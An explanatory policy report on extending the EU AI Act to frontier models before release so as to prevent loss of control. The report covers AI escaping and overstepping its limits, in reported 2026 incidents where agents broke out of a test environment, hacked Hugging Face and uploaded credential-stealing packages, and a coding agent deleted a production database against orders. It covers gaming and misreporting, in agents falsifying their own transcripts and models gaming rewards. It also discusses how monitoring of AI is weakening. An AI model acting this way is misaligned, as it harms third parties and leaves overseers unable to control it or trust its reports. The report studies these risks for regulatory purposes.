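# Binding Rules on AI Development to Prevent Loss of Control, Beyond the EU AI Act

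## Loss of control, and the AI Act in outline

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them in very large data centres. Besides answering questions, these models now act as "agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision, writing and running code, browsing the web and working alongside other agents. Binding rules to prevent loss of control would be laws, enforced with penalties, on how companies research, train and use such models. Much of what restrains the companies today is safety policies that each company wrote for itself and can change.

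The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act treats AI mainly as a product, so most of its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market, meaning that the company first makes it available in the EU. This approach suits products whose dangers begin when people use them, but it suits a frontier model less well if people could lose control of the model while it is still in the laboratory. The case for going beyond the Act therefore depends on what loss of control is and when it could happen.

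### Degrees of lost control

Researchers do not agree on how bad a situation must get before it counts as loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition and found none. They then compared two definitions that came out of large consultations. The EU's Code of Practice, a 2025 document whose signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

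The two definitions differ widely. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the Code's wording, since the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not under the Safety Report's wording, because regaining control was easy. A legally useful definition probably has to fall between them, requiring that regaining control be hard but not necessarily impossible.

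Stix and colleagues avoid the disagreement by sorting events into degrees based on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to end the harm).

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. The deleted database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
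- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

The upper limit of Deviation is about $1.4 billion in damage. This figure is the playbook's inflation-adjusted version of a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event once losses reached $1 billion. The limit is somewhat less precise than it looks, because the playbook uses economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same estimate on both axes of the chart. The playbook describes the boundaries as inexact and invites others to improve the method.

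The 130 works reviewed yielded 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which gave enough detail about the outcome to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others involve failures of critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The least costly comes to about $30 billion, some twenty times the upper limit of Deviation. The scenarios described in detail are therefore all disasters, far more severe than an event like the deleted database. Bounded loss of control is probably the most useful target for legislators, because it is bad enough to justify strict rules and people can still respond once it has begun. Deviations are too varied to forbid, but they are worth reporting because they may be the only warning of a more serious loss of control.

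In misuse, a person remains in control of the model but uses it to do harm, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Filtering requests and checking customers helps a good deal against misuse, but does very little against a model that evades its own developer. The two problems can overlap, for instance if someone deliberately releases an agent with orders to copy itself and then cannot stop it.

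Loss of control differs from ordinary malfunction mainly in whether operators can recover, and less in how the problem starts. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could begin either with misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or with a "pure malfunction", a fault that involves no such aims. For example, an agent that balances a power grid might start to make errors. If the operators can disconnect it and run the grid by hand, they have a malfunction. If they have dismissed the people who knew how to do that, the same errors could become a loss of control without the software being any more capable.

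### Where in a model's life control could slip

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages, which overlap in practice. For control, the biggest change between stages is in what the model can reach. In the playbook's terms, a system's affordances are the tools and resources through which it can affect the world, its permissions are what people allow it to do with them, and its deployment context is its task and the surroundings in which it works.

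Researchers begin work on a model by training small models to compare designs, data and training methods before they commit to an expensive run. These small models can do little harm, and nobody seriously fears losing control of them. The risk at this stage comes from the strong existing models that developers now use to speed up AI research, because a model that designs and runs experiments needs access to code and computing power.

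The next stage is pretraining, in which the developer feeds a very large network an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts it step by step to predict the data better. The model ordinarily has no tools during this run and takes no actions; it produces predictions, which an automatic procedure scores. It is hard to picture people losing control of a model during such a run. But pretraining creates much of the capability that everything later depends on, and stores it in the model's weights, a file of numbers that a thief could copy and that the developer can use before any outsider knows it exists.

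In reinforcement learning, the model starts to attempt tasks, often with tools and inside simulated computer systems, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. But a model can score highly without doing the task well. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating scores higher. Developers could lose control if a model breaks out of a badly sealed environment during training, or if it finishes training with habits that nobody notices until it has more resources.

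Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, gives a misaligned model more resources to exploit. An agent that helps build the next model may need access to the company's code, its computing clusters and perhaps the software that monitors other agents. If misaligned, it could weaken the safeguards around it or tamper with its successor's training. Stix and colleagues give AI research and development, critical infrastructure and the military as examples of high-stakes deployment contexts.

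METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also allowed more than one interpretation.

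Release, the final stage, greatly increases the risks from the earlier ones. Users give the model tasks its developer never thought of, connect it to their own systems and grant it permissions the developer would have refused. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. But release also brings outside scrutiny, which is largely missing from the earlier stages.

People could therefore lose control of a model, in the sense that it is acting and might not stop, at three of the five stages: reinforcement learning, internal deployment and release. The first two come before the event to which the Act ties most of its duties.

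### The evidence that danger can come before release

A released model had its capabilities in the laboratory first. Measurements of public models therefore give a lower bound on what developers had internally some time earlier, and those measurements have been rising fast.

The best-known of them is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and asked how long a task can get, in human time, before a model fails half the time. In its standard form the method fits a curve

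$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $h$ is the horizon. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half. If the user of a model wants success four times out of five, the tasks must be shorter: with $\beta = 1$, a quarter as long.

In March 2025, the best AI models could complete tasks that take people about an hour. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended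 work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at judgment tasks than at coding. Task length matters for control because an agent that works through a long task alone can take many actions between human checks.

The trend has held up better under reanalysis than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It does over most of the range, but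 the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in horizons looks more impressive than it was.

Long tasks would worry people less if they could see what the models were doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor a model is to have another model read both its actions and the reasoning it writes out before taking them. In May 2026 the institute warned that the properties this kind of oversight depends on were likely to weaken, and it then tracked them in tests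 of frontier models before deployment. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

This bears directly on the laboratory, which relies heavily on monitors to protect the systems around a misbehaving agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and incidents in 2026, including one during the institute's own testing, showed that agents sometimes do not.

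The only evidence about the strongest unreleased models is testimony. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Mills's sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release the models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

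The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so readers cannot tell what "impossible to control" meant. It might mean that a model got out of a sandbox, or that it kept finding ways around a rule. The companies' public replies are easier to assess. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Our responsibility starts in training". That is a notable concession from a developer, because a law that applies only from release would start later than the point at which Anthropic says its own responsibility begins.

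### Doubts about catastrophe

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. A time horizon measures skill at a certain kind of task, and monitorability measures how well people can watch a model. For a Bounded or Strict loss of control, a model would also need a tendency to act against its operators, or a fault with the same effect, together with enough access to do great harm and enough resilience to survive attempts to stop it. Nobody has measured that combination. One researcher expected models to be able to trick their overseers once they surpassed human intellect across virtually every field, and the unreleased models in the Axios report had not yet reached that point.

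Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives good reason to doubt that the charts carry over to ordinary work. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Extrapolating to the best models of September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 in Google's. A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, although he had little or no data from Anthropic and disputes the forecasts built on METR's measurements more than the measurements themselves.

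Other tests had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. METR's update also included tasks that required judgment. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing what to research, where success is slow to confirm. If judgment remains a bottleneck, AI-driven improvement of AI may speed up less than the coding results suggest.

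Mowshowitz follows the same evidence closely and reaches a very different conclusion. He reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in sight, and thinks everyone's death would be a likely result.

Stix and colleagues give no probability for any scenario, but they argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push more capable systems into more important places with broader permissions, until one of them has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a disaster. A single misalignment or malfunction would then be enough. Solving alignment would not end the danger, since malfunctions would still happen occasionally. The underlying arithmetic is that if the chance of disaster in any year is $p$, the chance of at least one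 disaster in $n$ years is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. But that holds only if $p$ stays above some floor. If safeguards improve fast enough for the yearly chance to keep shrinking, the total can remain small indefinitely. The argument is a decent reason to want lasting safeguards, but it doesn't predict when a disaster would happen.

A legislator can safely conclude only that developers have and use models before releasing them to the public, and that the means of monitoring those models are getting weaker. That is enough reason to ask whether the law should apply before release. How strict the law should be depends much more on the claims still in dispute.

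### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Because it is a regulation, the same text directly binds people, companies and authorities in all 27 member states. A directive, the other main instrument of EU law, sets a result and leaves each state to pass its own law to achieve it.

The AI Act is best known for its four risk levels for AI systems, as described by the European Commission. The highest level covers practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and apps that "undress" people in photographs. There have been nine banned practices since a 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus. High-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and safety components in transport, are lawful if the companies involved meet duties on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk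 systems carry transparency duties, so that people know, for example, that they are talking to a machine. All other systems are minimal risk and carry almost no duties under the Act.

The AI Act's risk tiers sort AI by what people use it for. Frontier models fit this scheme badly because the same model can mark exams, write malware detectors and chat about football. None of the Act's nine bans concerns loss of control.

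The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which is the part that matters for frontier development. It imposes duties on providers, defined as those who develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market. Every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

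Heavier duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. Systemic risk, in the Act's definition, is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale as other products take the model up. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Article 55 then obliges its provider to do four things:

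- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development as well as from its sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

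These phrases are broad, and Article 55 does not name any particular risk. Loss of control appears in the Act itself only in the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties. The preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to systemic-risk models, names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it has set in advance, and adds safeguards if it is not. It explains the outcome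 to the regulator in a report on the model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, so frontier developers have a single supervisor in Brussels. The office can demand information about the models and evaluate them. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

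The Act came into force in stages.

| Date | What took or takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

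Article 55 was binding law for a year before the Commission could fine providers who ignored it. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, when Brussels became "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

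## Where the AI Act stops inside the laboratory

A few provisions near the start of the AI Act determine whether the Commission can use its new powers on a model that is still in the laboratory. They rest on a distinction between AI models and AI systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a usable product built around a model, with an interface and usually some tools. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The two sets of rules fit together badly in places, which causes much of the dispute about how the Act applies inside laboratories.

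### Who and what the Act covers

Article 2(1) lists the groups to which the Act applies, and three of them matter for laboratories:

- (a) providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service in the EU;
- (b) deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, if they are established or located in the EU;
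- (c) providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the output of their system in the EU.

Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act applies to a system once either happens, but to a general-purpose model only once it is placed on the market. Since the duties in Article 55 fall on providers of models, a company can argue that they don't apply until it releases its model.

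The exclusions strengthen the argument. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and deployed solely for science, so it depends on the purpose of a finished model. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before the provider markets it or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

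The best evidence that the Act covers laboratories is in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. These help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

### Four routes to internal deployment

The Act does not mention internal deployment, whereas California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Act's omission could leave a model unsupervised for a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company might never release a model at all. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four ways the Act might still cover internal use.

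The most direct way to apply the Act to internal use is through its concept of "putting into service". A developer that gives its staff a coding agent has supplied a system for its own use, and the definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are employees or customers. However, the use must be "in the Union". An agent available to engineers in an EU office would probably qualify, but it is hard to see how an agent confined to California could.

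Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, so a company that gives a system to its own EU staff for their work might be supplying it commercially. Pistillo points out that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But he doubts that this is the natural meaning of the words. That reading would also leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and courts are usually reluctant to treat two terms in the same sentence as near-synonyms.

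Treating the developer as a deployer avoids that problem. When its staff in the EU use an internal agent under its authority, the company is a deployer even if it built the agent overseas. But deployers have far fewer duties than providers, and none under Article 55.

Under the last route, a company runs an AI research system in the United States and sends the results to colleagues who use them in Europe. Recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, which seems broad enough to include research results. The company could easily avoid this route by keeping the results out of Europe. One could also argue that a new model is itself an output of the system that helped design it, so selling the new model in the EU would be enough. Pistillo's examples do not extend to this case, and a court might well find the argument strained.

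### From systems to models

All four routes concern systems, so Pistillo needs another step to reach Article 55, which covers models. He finds it in Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal deployment nearly always involves such integration, because a developer can do little with a model without tools, code and computing power. The European Commission's help desk for the Act similarly says that agents will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems.

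Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models fell outside the Act, it would cover a company's narrower internal systems but not its most capable ones, which generally pose the greater risk. Recital 110 gives this argument some support because it lists models training other models among the systemic risks. Legislators evidently saw automated AI research as a hazard, and a company would do much of that research in-house.

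The step is plausible, but it relies heavily on a recital. Article 2 applies the Act to models only when a provider places them on the market, and a court would have to decide whether Recital 97 explains that condition or adds a new one. The recital's wording is also unclear. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence provides that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Together these sentences suggest that the exemption for internal use was meant for less capable models.

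A developer could answer that a model in research use before marketing does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), and so cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. But the recital limits this exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and an agent that also reviews contracts for the legal department would have another purpose. The word "sole" does not appear in the article itself, which weakens Pistillo's argument. The article also excepts only use "before" marketing, so it is unclear how the exception applies to a model that its developer will never market. One could conclude that it lasts forever, or that it never applies.

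Pistillo reconciles these provisions by putting the boundary at first use. Work on a model before anyone deploys it stays outside the Act under Article 2(8). Once the provider puts a system containing the model into service, inside or outside the company, the Act applies. After that point, the exclusion in Article 2(6) covers only models that the company built, and uses, purely for science.

This is probably the most coherent reading of the text that favours coverage, and it would cover internal deployment, where a misaligned agent might tamper with safeguards or with its successor. Its coverage of reinforcement learning is less clear. Pistillo leaves open whether Article 2(8) excludes all work before deployment or only some of it, and training a model to act inside simulated computer systems looks a lot like development activity. Even on his reading, an agent might therefore escape during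 training, before the Act applied.

### Science and product development

Much of the value of Pistillo's reading depends on whether automated AI research counts as scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research", but the Act defines neither. Under the recital, the Act does not apply to product-oriented research until the resulting system is put into service or placed on the market. It does apply to any other system used to carry out research, unless that system was built and deployed solely for science.

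Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research and development from work to develop a product or scale up its manufacture, based on scale and purpose. REACH eases some of its rules for scientific research and development, which it defines as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Conditions are controlled when measures are in place to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Work on products and manufacturing can take place in a full-size plant.

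Applied to AI, this would classify the study of "model organisms" as science. These are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault in a contained setting. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes internally, would usually qualify too. OpenAI did some of this research on a small model similar in architecture to the long-outdated GPT-2. Better reinforcement-learning methods for current systems, or ways to get more out of the company's chips, would count as product development.

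Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scale alone is a poor test of whether work is scientific research, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, and does not mention scale. Purpose alone is no easier to apply, since an AI system might devise a new way for networks to learn and publish it as science, and its developer might then build the next commercial model on it.

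These difficulties matter less for the central case, because a company that sells frontier models and uses an agent to improve the next one can hardly claim that science is the agent's sole purpose. A bigger worry is that Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models. A company could place an ordinary general-purpose model inside a system built only for research and claim the exclusion for the system. Pistillo treats this as an open question. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission promised to prioritize guidance on both research exclusions, although its examples came from medicine rather than frontier AI.

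### From pretraining to retirement

The Commission instead focuses on how long a provider's duties last. Its guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Everything the provider then does to develop the model, before or after release, is part of the same life, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission told the news site Tech Policy Press in September 2026 that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout the model's life, until its "retirement".

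The Act gives the lifecycle reading good support. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the law firm Freshfields traces the reading to Recitals 114 and 115, which concern risk assessment and cybersecurity over a model's whole life. The Code of Practice is more demanding, since its signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

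The reading is useful for a model that the company will sell in the EU. Release brings the model under the Act, and the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks from pretraining onwards. A company that did not consider containment until launch would already have broken the rules.

But a model that never goes on sale can't come under the Act through release. The guidelines set out how long the duties last for a model the Act covers, and Pistillo warns against confusing this with whether the Act covers a model at all. This creates a perverse incentive, because a company that markets its model accepts duties for the whole of its development, while one that keeps an equally dangerous model for its own use can argue that it has none.

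A court could also reject this reading. The guidelines do not bind companies or judges, although Bastians and Herbosch give them considerable weight because the Commission is the only enforcer of the Act's rules on models. The Commission's page *Scope and objectives* also lists research, development and prototyping before release among the Act's exemptions. That is hard to reconcile with duties from pretraining onwards, unless those duties apply only retrospectively.

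### A model in testing that later goes on sale

Suppose a company is testing a model today and intends to sell it in the EU in six months. On the Commission's reading, the company must already be assessing the model for loss of control and containing it accordingly. Article 2(8), however, read literally, puts the test outside the AI Office's authority. Bastians and Herbosch describe a compromise that some writers favour, in which the duties apply from the start of development but cannot be enforced until the launch.

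That would make the Act a partial deterrent. The AI Office could punish careless testing afterwards, if the evidence survived, but it might be unable to stop a dangerous test while it was happening. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, or to restrict its availability on the EU market. These powers do little about a model that is not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. He attributed this to the Act being product legislation.

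A company might also abandon the model after a bad test. The release that would have made its duties enforceable would then never happen.

### A model used only inside a US company

Now suppose a US company builds a model to automate its AI research, offers it to nobody, and gives access only to staff in the United States. The lifecycle reading does not cover this model because it has not been released. Pistillo's reading does not cover it either, because nobody puts the system into service, deploys it or uses its output in the EU. The research exclusions are not the reason, since improving the next commercial model is product development.

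On his reading, if the company gave one engineer in Dublin access, the system would be in service in the Union, Recital 97 would treat its model as placed on the market, and Article 55 would then apply in full. The company could avoid this by blocking access for its European staff. For loss of control this is the worst of the gaps, because a model that helps to build its successor is as dangerous in California as in Dublin.

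### A model that escapes

Models from several AI companies broke out of tests in 2026. The most serious known case involved two OpenAI models, the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had set them a cybersecurity test inside a sealed environment. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, the models worked out that the answers were available on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They escaped the test environment and broke into the platform's production systems, exposing some internal datasets and several credentials. Bastians and Herbosch report that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that some falsified their own transcripts. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed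 the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

Anthropic found that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it took to be within the scope of the test.

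The Hugging Face breach comes close to the case of a model entering a European company's systems, because Hugging Face operates around the world and the breach affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews interview in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

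The comparison makes sense as policy, but its legal basis is weak. Article 2(1) does not list effects on the EU market among the Act's triggers. The closest provision covers output used in the Union, but the victim of a hack does not use the attacker's output in any ordinary sense. The rules on testing in real-world conditions, which Recital 25 preserves, do not help much either, because they were written for planned trials of high-risk systems.

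A safer argument relies on the company's other products. OpenAI sells systemic-risk models in the EU, including one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The argument would have been much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could treat the breach as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its information requests, and formal proceedings could follow within weeks.

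Some experts worry less about the Act's scope than about what the AI Office could achieve. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the legal powers but lacks resources and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can claim to have fixed the fault or switched to a different model. He would rather hold companies to the Code they signed. He also wants regulators to clarify what they can demand, which might include limits on a model's internet access until the provider solves the problem.

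### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents", a term the Act defines only for AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, it might exclude the most serious AI breakout on record, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense and "property" here seems to mean physical things.

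The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as reportable, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this wording allows the attacker to be a model, which also fits the Code. On their analysis, the Hugging Face breach was reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and the report also had to cover the unreleased model, which could not have triggered the duty by itself. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office.

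OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its operators deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI maintained that the agents sought internet access only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

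In September, independent security researchers made OpenAI's role public. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. It has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

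Soares and Euractiv both describe the RubyGems report as required by the Act. That is probably right on the Commission's broad view of cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear-cut than either article implies. Euractiv notes that the Act leaves unclear how serious an incident must be, and a provider could also dispute whether the Act covered the models involved. The difference between OpenAI's two decisions suggests that it reads the duty narrowly. A narrow reading carries little risk for a company if outsiders never find the incident, and regulators depend on these reports to learn about models they cannot otherwise see. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide "how, when, and what to report" after a breakout.

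### What an extension would have to change

The Commission could settle some of these disputes through guidance, and a court could settle others. If the Union legislates again, the most important change is to bring systemic-risk models under the Act when the large pretraining run starts, as well as on release, whether or not the developer ever planned to sell them. Legislators would have to amend two definitions. The definition of a provider currently covers only developers that market something or put a system into service, so a company that did neither would have no duties even if its model were covered. The definition in Article 3(63) would have to stop excluding models in research use, at least for systemic-risk models.

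Article 2(8) needs a similar exception, so that the exclusion for research and testing no longer applies to systemic-risk models. The duties would then be enforceable during training, not just after launch. This would close the gap that Pistillo's reading leaves at reinforcement learning and cover models that a company abandons after a bad test.

A single sentence added to Article 2(6) might be enough to establish that using AI to build or improve a systemic-risk model is not scientific research for the purposes of the exclusion. A second sentence should require both the system and the model inside it to qualify for the exclusion, which would stop a company from escaping the rules by putting a general-purpose model inside a research tool.

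The geographic limit is harder to fix. Attaching the duties to the company would best address the case of the US research model. Any developer that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU would owe the same duties for all its other models of that class, wherever it keeps them and whoever uses them. The company could then not avoid the duties by blocking its Dublin office from using the model. A developer with no business in the EU would still not be covered.

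The Act could address escapes by covering any model that acts on computer systems in the EU without permission, even if nobody has marketed it. Bastians and Herbosch propose a similar extension of incident reporting to purely internal models with a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, though they doubt that the present text supports it. A rule on escapes could apply only once the harm had begun, so it would supplement the earlier changes, not replace them.

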